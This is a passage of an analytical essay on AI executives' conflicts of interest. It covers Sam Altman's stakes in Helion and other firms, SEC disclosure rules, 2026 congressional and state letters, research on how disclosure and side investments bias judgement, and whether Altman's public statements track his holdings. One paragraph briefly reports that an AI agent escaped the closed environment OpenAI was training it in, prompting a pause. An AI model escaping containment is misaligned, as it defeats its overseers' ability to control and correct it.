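But the exemption for insiders who own less than 10% of the other company would leave large gaps. Helion would fall under the rule because Altman owns much more than 10% of it. OpenAI could probably leave his interest in the Reddit deal out of its prospectus, because he owned 7.6% of Reddit at the time. OpenAI would no doubt describe its contract with Cerebras, but might not have to mention that Altman and Brockman owned Cerebras shares.

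The rule also covers only deals that a company has made or is proposing, so OpenAI would not have to disclose the investment in Helion that it rejected. A rejected proposal may be the best evidence of what a conflicted executive wanted and whether the board was willing to refuse it.

The rule may become weaker before OpenAI goes public. The legal news site Mondaq reported that SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested raising the $120,000 threshold. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) noted that he also mentioned the possibility of replacing it with a more general test of what matters to investors. A higher threshold would hardly affect OpenAI's biggest deals. A general test could matter more, because it would give the company more room to argue that a conflict was too minor to disclose. But it could also require more disclosure if the SEC applied it to small stakes in very large contracts,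 which the 10% exemption now lets companies leave out.

### The two letters of May 2026

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 that the committee was investigating whether people used nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they had invested in. He asked OpenAI for a briefing from the officer responsible for the audit committee's work on conflicts. He also asked for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict policies, and set a deadline of 22 May.

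Comer's theory about donated money doesn't fit the Helion proposal very well. OpenAI never made the investment, and by 2026 most of its money came from investors and customers. The charity would still have borne part of any loss through its shares. Comer's request for the conflict policies makes sense whether or not his theory is right, because outsiders can't evaluate rules they haven't seen.

Four days later, ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to the SEC. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, from the West Virginia Attorney General's Office. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported their argument that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares. Many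 pension funds hold every stock in an index, so they would own OpenAI once it joined that index, even if they had concerns about Altman.

The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to disclose four things, according to Columbia Gorge News:

- all of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or might in future
- every deal he had sought from OpenAI that would help one of his companies, including any that the board rejected
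- the circumstances of his dismissal in 2023, including what the board found about his failure to disclose investments
- the arrangements for managing his conflicts after a listing.

The first two requests go well beyond the SEC's ordinary rules. They would cover the Reddit deal and the rejected investment in Helion, but might not cover Altman's request that SoftBank invest in Helion, since he wasn't asking OpenAI to take part.

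It is unclear what either letter achieved. No briefing or documents from OpenAI appear to have become public. The SEC doesn't have to grant the attorneys general's requests. It normally publishes its correspondence with a company only after the listing, so investors may buy shares before they can see what the SEC asked about Altman.

OpenAI did not immediately comment on either letter, according to Bloomberg Law and Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. The closest thing to a reply was Taylor's testimony, given between the two letters, that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a *Wall Street Journal* article posted online by Infinity Compliance, reported the testimony. Taylor joined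 the board after Altman's dismissal, so he may be right about the later period even if the earlier directors learned too little.

Both letters have a political side. All ten attorneys general are Republicans (Montana Public Radio, 2026), and Comer had supported Musk's government cost-cutting project the year before. The letters arrived during Musk's lawsuit against Altman and relied on the *Journal*'s reporting rather than evidence of their own. But Musk and Altman were both allies of President Trump, so the letters were not simply an attack on a political opponent. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups also asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its conflicts.

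### Does disclosure make advice more honest?

Disclosure should help people discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in six jars, which the students saw only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received advice from another student who had examined the jars up close. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others did when the estimator guessed high.

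Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50 per jar on average, and estimators guessed about $14. When advisers had a conflict that the estimators didn't know about, they suggested about $20 and the estimators guessed about $17. When the estimators knew about the conflict, the advisers suggested about $24 and the estimators guessed about $18. Estimators who knew discounted the advice by about $6 instead of a little over $3, but the advice had gone up by $4, so their guesses still rose. They earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

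Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons why disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount what they say, and they may feel freer to give biased advice once they have warned people about it. The second reason is more worrying for AI laboratories, because an executive who has declared a stake in a company might then feel entitled to push for a deal with it.

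The experiment is a poor model of a boardroom in some ways, though. The students were strangers playing for small sums, and the estimators could not question their advisers or switch to others. Later experiments suggest these details matter. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure worked better when people could punish advisers who misled them. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) stated their result in their title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*.

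Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on a conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, so that they could tell people they had none. This may be the best argument for making executives publish their holdings, although it applies better to future investments than to ones they already own.

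*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found another problem with disclosure. When advisers disclosed a conflict, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. It seems likely to be greater when the adviser is the boss. OpenAI could apply these findings by having its lawyers tell staff about Altman's stake in a company, and by letting staff send their assessments to the audit committee without Altman seeing them.

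### What would work better?

Selling the outside stake is the most complete remedy, because the executive would no longer gain from a contract or a faster buildout. It is also the hardest remedy for someone in Altman's position. His Helion shares were worth about $4.6 billion at the June 2026 valuation, roughly nine times what Helion raised in that round. A quick sale would probably bring in much less, and investors might take it as a sign that he had lost faith in the company. He would also owe tax on the gain, because company executives can't use the deferral that is often available to federal officials who have to sell assets to avoid a conflict.

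He could instead give shares to a charity over several years, as Amodei has begun to do with some of his Anthropic stock. He would no longer profit from them personally, but he might still want their price to rise.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages a person's investments without telling the owner what they are. This works reasonably well for ordinary shares, which a trustee can quickly sell and replace. But if Altman put his Helion shares in a blind trust, he would still know they were there until the trustee sold them. For this reason, the rules for federal officials treat an official as still having a conflict over each original asset until the trustee has disposed of it.

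A laboratory could also refuse to do business with any company in which a senior executive owns more than, say, 1%. That would have ruled out the agreements with Reddit and Helion but allowed the Cerebras contract, and Stripe would have been close to the limit. The rule is easy to enforce once the laboratory knows what its executives own. The laboratory might occasionally lose the best supplier, so the board could allow exceptions if it published its reasons and compared rival offers. But the rule would not address an executive's financial interest in the industry's growth.

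A public register of executives' holdings would be cheaper than any of these measures. British members of parliament already register large shareholdings, and a laboratory could require the same of its leaders without waiting for a law. A register would let directors, employees and journalists spot a conflict before a deal is signed, though it wouldn't remove the conflict. It should include stakes in companies that have never dealt with the laboratory.

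| Remedy | Stops the executive profiting from a contract? | Removes the interest in a faster buildout? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or gift of the stake | Yes | Yes, for that stake |
| Blind trust | Only after the trustee sells | Only after the trustee sells |
| Ban on dealing | Yes, above the chosen threshold | No |
| Public register | No, but makes it easier to detect | No |

A partial sale may be the most realistic option for Altman. If he cut his Helion stake to 5%, a one-third fall in Helion's value from its June level would cost him about $260 million instead of $1.5 billion. But his stake would then be below the SEC's 10% threshold, and OpenAI might no longer have to disclose his interest in its deals with Helion unless other insiders' shares brought the total back up to 10%. He would need to disclose the remaining stake voluntarily, or OpenAI would have to require him to.

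## Does research show that side investments sway judgement?

Asking executives to sell or publish their holdings makes most sense if outside investments affect what people decide or believe. The best evidence comes from other jobs. Researchers have studied legislators who owned bank shares, stock analysts whose employers did business with the companies they rated, and auditors who judged their own clients.

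### Bank shares and the 2008 rescue

In autumn 2008 the US Congress voted on whether to spend $700 billion rescuing the financial system. The House of Representatives rejected the first bill on 29 September and passed an amended one on 3 October. Of the 434 House members, 126 owned shares in banks or life insurers, which stood to gain from the rescue. *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (Tahoun and van Lent, 2019) found that these members were more likely than their colleagues to vote for each bill.

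Representatives who owned bank shares might have backed the rescue for reasons unrelated to their own money. For example, they may also have had many voters who worked in banks. Tahoun and van Lent therefore took account of local jobs in finance, mortgage defaults, voters' opposition to the rescue, donations from financial firms, party and ideology. They also matched shareholders with similar colleagues who owned no such shares, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups in the first vote.

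| Comparison | Chance of a yes vote, shareholders | Chance of a yes vote, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 67% | 41% | 26 points |
| First vote, matched on party, donations and voter opposition | – | – | 12 points |
| First vote, matched on ideology, donations and voter opposition | – | – | 13 points |
| Second vote | 73% | 54% | 19 points |
| Second vote, districts strongly against the rescue | 76% | 44% | 32 points |

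A gap of 12 or 13 points is still large, but people who believe that banks are vital to the economy may be more likely to buy bank shares and to vote for a rescue. Tahoun and van Lent tested this explanation in several ways. Fifty-six representatives had owned financial shares in the previous few years but held none at the start of 2008. If a belief in banking explained the votes, these former shareholders should also have leaned towards yes, but they didn't. Some may have sold because they had lost faith in banks, which would weaken the test. Owning financial shares also didn't predict votes on other subjects, such as a trade agreement with Peru.

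The most persuasive test used the pension plans of 84 representatives' spouses, because a legislator doesn't control the return on a spouse's pension. Representatives whose spouses' plans lost money in 2008 were about 23% more likely to support the first bill. But the sample is small, the result was weaker for the second vote, and the returns cover all of 2008, including almost three months after the votes.

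In the Senate, most measures of personal wealth had no clear link with the vote. There are fewer senators, so an effect would be harder to detect, and they voted when the danger to the economy had become more obvious.

Tahoun and van Lent concluded in an early draft that wealth, rather than belief in the financial sector, explained the votes. The published version says, more cautiously, that the data can't distinguish a wish to protect one's money from a belief in banks or from better information, since shareholders may have understood the crisis sooner by watching their shares fall. Altman could similarly say that investing in energy taught him how much power AI would need.

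### Deliberate slant or sincere optimism?

An overly optimistic opinion may be deliberately slanted or sincerely mistaken, and outsiders usually can't tell which. In *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (2009), Malmendier and Shanthikumar found a way to distinguish the two among stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy.

Many analysts work for investment banks that also earn fees by helping companies sell new shares. An analyst is called "affiliated" with a company if the analyst's bank has recently helped it sell shares. Analysts publish a recommendation, from 1 ("strong sell") to 5 ("strong buy"), and a forecast of the company's earnings. Managers like high recommendations, but just before they announce results they prefer low forecasts, which are easier to beat. An analyst who wants to please managers will therefore combine a high recommendation with a low forecast,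 while one who sincerely believes in the company should be optimistic in both.

The study covered about 2,500 securities between 1994 and 2002. Among companies that had recently issued shares, affiliated analysts gave an average recommendation of 4.02, compared with 3.87 from other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were 7 cents a share lower. The further an affiliated analyst's recommendation for a stock was above the consensus, the lower his earnings forecast for that stock tended to be relative to other forecasts. Unaffiliated analysts showed no such pattern. The difference persisted among analysts who were affiliated with some companies and not others, so it wasn't simply that banks with underwriting business employed a different sort of person.

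This is good evidence of deliberate slant, though 0.15 on a five-point scale is a small difference. The test can detect slant only when it outweighs the analyst's real opinion, so it doesn't rule out sincere over-optimism in the same people. The test also showed a lot of apparent slant among unaffiliated analysts, perhaps because their firms earn commissions when clients trade. Earlier studies disagreed about whether underwriting or trading commissions mattered more.

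Comparing AI executives' public and private statements could help reveal slant, because slant tends to vary with the audience. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes research in which analysts issued over-optimistic public recommendations while giving useful information to a small circle of fund managers. Executives who slant their public statements might similarly be more pessimistic in private emails or in warnings to their boards. If their optimism is sincere, the comparison would reveal nothing.

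### Do people stay biased when accuracy pays?

Paying people to be accurate can show whether an interest changes what they really believe. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students played the two sides in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded. They were rewarded for guessing close to the actual award, which was $30,560. The plaintiffs' guesses were still $21,783 higher than the defendants' on average.

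The gap fell to $4,676 among students the researchers had asked to list the weaknesses in their own case. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. If executives are like these students, admitting a conflict of interest won't protect their judgement, but having to write out the case against a deal might.

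Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people giving more weight to facts that favour their own side. They also review a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found signs of the same bias outside the laboratory. Experts can be biased too. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on civil lawsuits, psychologists who thought the prosecution had hired them rated defendants as more dangerous than did those who thought the defence had.

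But the effect may be smaller than the early experiments suggested. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated a 1995 version of the lawsuit experiment, which compared people who learned their side before reading the evidence with people who learned it afterwards. As in the original, those who knew their side first settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a statistical comparison of the two studies favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success because the difference was in the same direction.

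*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from a large accounting firm on five imaginary cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. Half read that they worked for the company, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. When the auditors worked out the right figures themselves, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The experiment may understate the problem, because all the auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after an accounting scandal, and the consent form told them that the study was about bias.

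In a second experiment by the same researchers, 112 people in groups of four acted out the sale of a company, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value, knowing that only the experimenters would see the estimate. They earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of a figure set by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

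Some advisers received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. The type of incentive made no significant difference to their private estimates. Taking a side biased people even when they had nothing to gain. The experiment had only 56 advisers split among six conditions, with a few dollars at stake, so it could easily have missed an effect of money. The result still casts doubt on the view that outside investments are the main source of bias, because the head of an AI laboratory is already on a side and would still be on it after selling every outside share.

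These results fit the theory of "moral seduction" described in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), which holds that conflicts of interest compromise professionals more than they realise. Checking whether such a person is sincere would therefore not reveal the bias.

### Are companies that deal with insiders worth less?

If conflicts of interest lead to bad decisions, companies that do business with their own insiders should do worse. *Valuation of firms that disclose related party transactions* (Kohlbeck and Mayhew, 2010) found that, among companies in the S&P 1500, a broad US index, those that disclosed such deals in 2001 had significantly lower market valuations than those that didn't, and slightly lower returns afterwards. *Do related party transactions affect family firm valuations?* (Kohlbeck, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found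 that family firms still led by their founders made more of these deals. Investors usually pay a premium for founder-led family firms, but the premium was smaller when the firm disclosed related-party transactions.

Neither result shows that the deals caused the lower valuations. A badly run company may be worth less anyway and also tolerate more self-dealing. The same problem affects a 2017 study by Kohlbeck and Mayhew that linked insiders' deals with a poor "tone at the top". *Discussion of Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?*, a published response to that study, discusses causation.

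A 2006 rule change offers somewhat better evidence. The SEC began requiring public companies to describe how they review related-party transactions. Lu, in *Economic consequences of corporate governance disclosure*, found that S&P 1500 companies then made fewer of these transactions, and that the reduction was associated with higher market value relative to assets, especially at companies with weak oversight. This suggests that OpenAI's failure to publish its conflict policy may matter, although other things also changed for public companies in those years.

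Many related-party deals seem to be harmless or even useful. An insider may know a supplier well enough to save the company time and risk. Saurabh (2023) found in *Separating abusive from efficient related-party transactions* that in India, deals that were part of a company's ordinary operations could make it more efficient, while others looked abusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Narcissism, Related-Party Transactions, and the Limits of Disclosure* (2026) describes a study of S&P 1500 companies from 2011 to 2022 in which such deals were associated with better performance when the chief executive scored low on narcissism. The narcissism score depends partly on how much more the chief executive earns than the next best-paid executive, so it may measure power as much as personality.

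By this standard, OpenAI's dealings with Stripe look harmless, while its right to buy fusion power from Helion is harder to call ordinary business.

### Do the findings apply to very rich founders?

The sums in these studies are tiny compared with Altman's. The 126 representatives together held between $23 million and $75 million of financial shares, or roughly $185,000 to $590,000 each. They had also put about as much of their money into finance as an ordinary stock market fund would, whereas Helion makes up most of Altman's known wealth. If a modest stake can sway a vote, a concentrated one worth billions might do more, though another billion dollars changes a billionaire's life very little. The large gap in voting is also a little suspicious given such small holdings, and would make sense if the shares partly reflected opinions the legislators already held.

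Public scrutiny doesn't seem to remove the problem. The representatives had disclosed their shares and were voting on the biggest news story in the country, yet in the second vote the gap between shareholders and others was widest where voters most disliked the rescue. Having to answer to someone may still help. Among representatives with no opponent in the next election, shareholders were 32 percentage points more likely than others to vote yes, compared with 18.5 points among those who faced a contest. FMG's *Financial policymaking after crises* similarly reports that, across democracies, politicians who couldn't run again because of term limits were much more likely to change the rules after a financial crisis in ways that suited their private interests.

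Altman does not stand for election, although a board dismissed him once, and Musk can hardly be removed from SpaceX at all. Press scrutiny may therefore restrain AI founders less than it restrains politicians, even when it is equally close.

Founders also get few chances to learn from their mistakes. An analyst finds out every few months whether his forecast was right, while the head of a laboratory may decide only once whether to plan for 50 gigawatts of power, and won't know the result for a decade. Babcock and colleagues argue that experience would cure a litigant's bias only after many disappointing verdicts, and only if he blamed his own judgement for them instead of the judges.

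### Which came first, the belief or the investment?

Because people invest in what they already believe in, AI investors would be more optimistic than other people even if owning the shares didn't change anyone's opinion. Suppose that 1,000 wealthy people can invest in AI suppliers, and half of them expect very fast progress. If 40% of these believers and 10% of the doubters invest, the investors will include 200 believers and 50 doubters. Believers will then make up 80% of investors but only 40% of those who didn't invest. Someone who saw only these percentages might conclude that owning the shares made people twice as likely to expect very fast progress, even though it changed nobody's mind.

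Studies of stock analysts have the same problem. Analysts may choose to follow companies they already like, and a bank may seek a company's business because its analyst is enthusiastic. The laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random, but a side in a pretend lawsuit is not an investment. The study of Congress covers real investments and an important decision, but the legislators chose their own shares. None of these studies combines random assignment with large personal investments and important decisions.

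Belief and investment can also reinforce each other. Even if Altman believed in fusion before he acquired his stake in Helion, the stake could make him slower to change his mind if the evidence turned against fusion. An investor's response to bad news would be better evidence of this bias than his level of optimism. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts took 68 days longer than others to downgrade a stock, but only 8 days longer to upgrade one. Those analysts probably delayed deliberately, but a sincere believer who examined bad news more sceptically than good news could produce the same pattern.

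## Do executives' statements about pace and risk follow their holdings?

Researchers have timed how quickly stock analysts react to bad news, but outsiders can't do this for AI executives, who don't issue ratings. Executives do write essays, give interviews and testify, and Altman was writing about AI before OpenAI existed. Comparing the dates of his statements and investments gives a rough test of whether his views followed his financial interests.

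If Altman's outside stakes shaped what he says, he should talk a lot about shortages of power and chips, support a fast buildout and resist attempts to slow it down. His tone should also shift after he buys or sells a stake. Such a shift would be the most important evidence, because almost anyone who runs an AI laboratory has reasons to want more chips and fewer delays, whatever their investments.

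The idea that Altman's statements follow his holdings would be weaker if he had said the same things before he owned the stakes, or if executives without such stakes said them too. It would also be weaker if his tone changed while his holdings stayed the same, or if he backed a measure that would reduce demand for electricity.

### Altman's statements from 2015 to 2026

In early 2015, while running Y Combinator, Altman published two essays about AI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Many people agreed it would be dangerous but thought it was impossible or very far off, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking". In the second essay, he asked governments to regulate AI. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and past a certain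 point they might have to work on computers cut off from the internet. He "especially" thanked Dario Amodei for reading drafts.

Altman was already investing in AI while alarmed about it. That June he told a conference that AI would probably bring about the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) also reported that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research if he were president, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research.

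His public position was similar in May 2023, although by then he ran OpenAI and chaired Helion. He asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and two weeks later he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023).

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Sam Altman said that AI would use far more power than people expected and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough". He suggested nuclear fusion or much cheaper solar power with storage. "It motivates us to go invest more in fusion," Reuters quoted him as saying. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) reported that he expected the demand to force more investment in technologies that don't burn carbon. By April, Fortune (2024) was discussing the solar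 startup Exowatt, in which he had also invested, as one possible answer.

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing on competition with China. This time he stressed that American AI must not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. He asked senators to help bring about "dual revolutions" in AI and energy, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. He also predicted a decade of "abundant intelligence and abundant energy", according to Barchart.

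In the essay *Abundant Intelligence*, published on 23 September 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI's vision was a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. That would be 52 gigawatts a year, or about 4% of US generating capacity, which OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) put at 1,251 gigawatts. To power all of it, Helion would have to finish 20 plants the size of Orion every week.

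The latest statement seems to point the other way. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but said keeping people in control was also a reason to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

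| Date | What Altman said | His known energy interests | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | AI may be the greatest threat to humanity, and governments should regulate it | An early stake in Helion, or none yet | No |
| May 2023 | Congress should license the most capable models; AI poses a risk of extinction | Helion's chairman, with at least $375 million invested; early investor in Oklo | No |
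| January 2024 | AI needs an energy breakthrough, perhaps in fusion | The same, with a deal pending to take Oklo public | Yes |
| May 2025 | Regulation must not slow American AI, which needs more infrastructure | About $1.65 billion of Helion; investments in Oklo and Exowatt | Yes |
| September 2025 | OpenAI wants to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure a week | The same | Yes |
| November 2026 | Laboratories should limit how far AI exceeds people | $4.1–5.2 billion of Helion | Mostly no |

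Three of the six statements fit the prediction, but even a perfect match would have been weak evidence. Altman's Helion stake and OpenAI both became more valuable over these years, and AI models became much more capable. If his enthusiasm for data centres also rose, the table couldn't show which of these three trends caused it.

### Did his tone change when his holdings did?

Altman's largest known purchase was his $375 million investment in Helion in 2021. His requests to the Senate in 2023 were at least as strict as the ideas in his 2015 essay, so he hadn't become noticeably more relaxed about AI by then. If the purchase affected what he said about danger, the effect took more than a year and a half to appear.

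The clearest change came between the two Senate hearings. Altman bought more Helion shares and took Oklo public in that time, so the timing is consistent with his statements following his holdings. But Tech Policy Press described the 2025 hearing as a notable shift in posture for some of the industry's leaders, with Altman as one example, and the witnesses from Microsoft, the chip company AMD and CoreWeave also asked for a hands-off approach. Fortune described the senators as largely friendly and deferential, and the hearing was about beating China, so even a witness with no investments had good reason to talk less about licences and more about speed.

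Altman's statements in autumn 2026 offer a better test because his known holdings hardly changed. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that some people were so worried about losing control of AI that they wanted to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took this as a dig at Amodei in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In September Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared safety standards, and in November he proposed the limits. Between the interview and the proposal, an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. This incident explains his change of tone better than his known holdings do.

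He also told Senra that he had been wrong to expect GPT-4 to change the economy quickly, and that he now thought society would take longer to adapt. An investor trying to raise expectations of electricity demand would be unlikely to volunteer this. Popular Science reported that he had said something similar at Davos, where he predicted that AI would change the world "much less than we all think". That remark might have reassured regulators, but it didn't help the case for building power plants.

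### Three explanations

Altman may simply believe what he says. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said he had always thought building AGI and making it good for the world would be one of the most exciting things anyone could do. He also said he had wanted to use Y Combinator to push more people into difficult technologies. Those views could have led him separately to OpenAI, Helion and his calls for more power plants.

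In another 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman called intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress". He expected the cost of AI to fall close to the cost of the electricity that runs it. Anyone who believes this has a reason to invest in electricity. Altman backed Helion about ten years before publishing the essay, but he could have held the belief for much longer.

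OpenAI's own interests could also explain Altman's essay *Abundant Intelligence*, since the company needs chips and power whatever he owns. The essay came out one day after OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came into use. Altman's stake in Helion does not explain that timing. He wrote in the essay that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue" and promised to discuss financing later.

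The other witnesses at the 2025 hearing wanted much the same help. *Big tech warns electricity, NEPA bottlenecks threaten AI build-out* (Marshall, 2025) reported that executives from Microsoft and elsewhere told senators that slow permits and a lack of workers were holding back data centres. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* complained that the executives made specific requests of the government but were vague about what AI could do for it. This is a fair criticism, but it applies to the whole panel. AMD and CoreWeave had obvious commercial reasons to ask for help, since they sell computing power. Anthropic, whose founders have no known energy stakes, is a cleaner comparison. In March 2025 it urged the White House to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

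When everyone says the same thing, the statement reveals little about any one person's motives. Suppose that 90% of laboratory heads without energy stakes would ask for more power, and 95% of those whose stakes had influenced them would do so. (Both figures are invented.) Someone who began by thinking it 50% likely that Altman's stakes influenced him should, after hearing him ask, raise that to only about 51%:

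0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Statements are more useful when the interests of a laboratory and a power investor conflict. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a second. A billion such queries a day would need only about 14 megawatts, less than a third of Orion's planned output. Training models and running agents takes far more, but publicising such a low figure still makes more sense for the head of OpenAI, who wants people to stop worrying about his product's electricity use, than for a power investor.

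Altman's remarks about fusion at Davos are the best evidence that his stakes influence what he says. OpenAI needs electricity but not fusion in particular, and he proposed the technology in which he had invested most. He also said there was no way to get there without a breakthrough of that kind. It isn't clear how far ahead "there" was, but AI has advanced a long way since then without one. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and Helion still hadn't sold any electricity. Altman might have overestimated how much AI would depend on fusion because he had spent a decade as Helion's chairman, but an engineer who had always loved fusion could have made the same mistake.

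The two interests would also differ if OpenAI bought too much computing capacity, because OpenAI would lose money on what it couldn't use while its suppliers' owners might still gain from the sale. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote that the aim was to add capacity "against credible demand" rather than to build the most infrastructure. That sounds more cautious than the goal of a gigawatt a week, but she was writing ten months later, and about how to pay for projects rather than a distant goal. If records showed Altman repeatedly pressing for more capacity than Friar's staff thought OpenAI could use, his stakes would become a more likely explanation.

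| Evidence | Sincere belief | OpenAI's interests | Outside stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He warned of extinction before OpenAI existed | Fits well | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| He asked for licences after the 2021 Helion investment | Fits well | Fits if licences hold back competitors | Doesn't fit |
| He said AI needed a breakthrough such as fusion | Fits | Fits partly | Fits well |
| He published *Abundant Intelligence* a day after the Nvidia letter | Fits | Fits well | Fits weakly |
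| He played down the energy a query uses | Fits if he thinks the figure is right | Fits well | Doesn't fit |
| He proposed limits after an agent escaped | Fits well | Fits if the limits also bind competitors | Fits weakly |

OpenAI's interests and sincere belief can together explain everything in the table. The stakes may still have strengthened his views, but little can be explained only by them.

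### Musk and the pause letter

In March 2023, while he was starting xAI, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

The pause would barely have slowed xAI. It had no model close to GPT-4, so it could have spent the six months hiring researchers, buying chips and training smaller models. Its first model, Grok, came out that November and was weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to stop work on its next model while a new competitor caught up, so someone who wanted to slow his rivals for selfish reasons would have been happy to sign.

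But Musk warned about AI for years before he had a lab to protect. In 2014 he compared building it to "summoning the demon", and he co-founded OpenAI partly because he feared what Google might do with AI. Many academics with no AI company also signed the letter. Musk's signature is therefore weak evidence of his motives, because he would probably have signed whether he was frightened, competitive or both.

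His support for a California bill, SB 1047, is somewhat better evidence. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Musk backed it in August 2024, when it would have applied to xAI as well, and OpenAI opposed it. He may have expected the rules to hurt OpenAI more. Still, he supported a specific law that was close to passing, which is riskier for a company than signing a letter that nobody has to obey. (The governor vetoed it.)

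Musk has warned about AI but still spends billions of dollars a quarter on it. A person who expects others to build dangerous AI anyway could sincerely want everyone to pause and also want to win if they don't. The same reasoning could be used by someone who cared only about winning.

### Amodei and Hassabis

Amodei forecasts fast progress and has no known energy investments. He predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Wheatley calls him one of the industry's biggest advocates of government regulation, and in June 2026 Amodei warned that Anthropic's own Mythos model presented "very real risks" to cybersecurity.

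He also signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter that the chief executive of the competing laboratory Safe Superintelligence had signed too, along with chief scientists and co-founders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories asked for the option to slow down, which commits them to less than a pause would.

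Amodei shows that a laboratory head can expect rapid progress without a stake in a power company. He still has a financial interest in the pace of AI, though, because a slowdown could cost him several times as much as it would cost Altman. If money alone decided what executives said, Amodei would resist regulation more than Altman does, but in 2026 he seemed to want more of it than Altman did.

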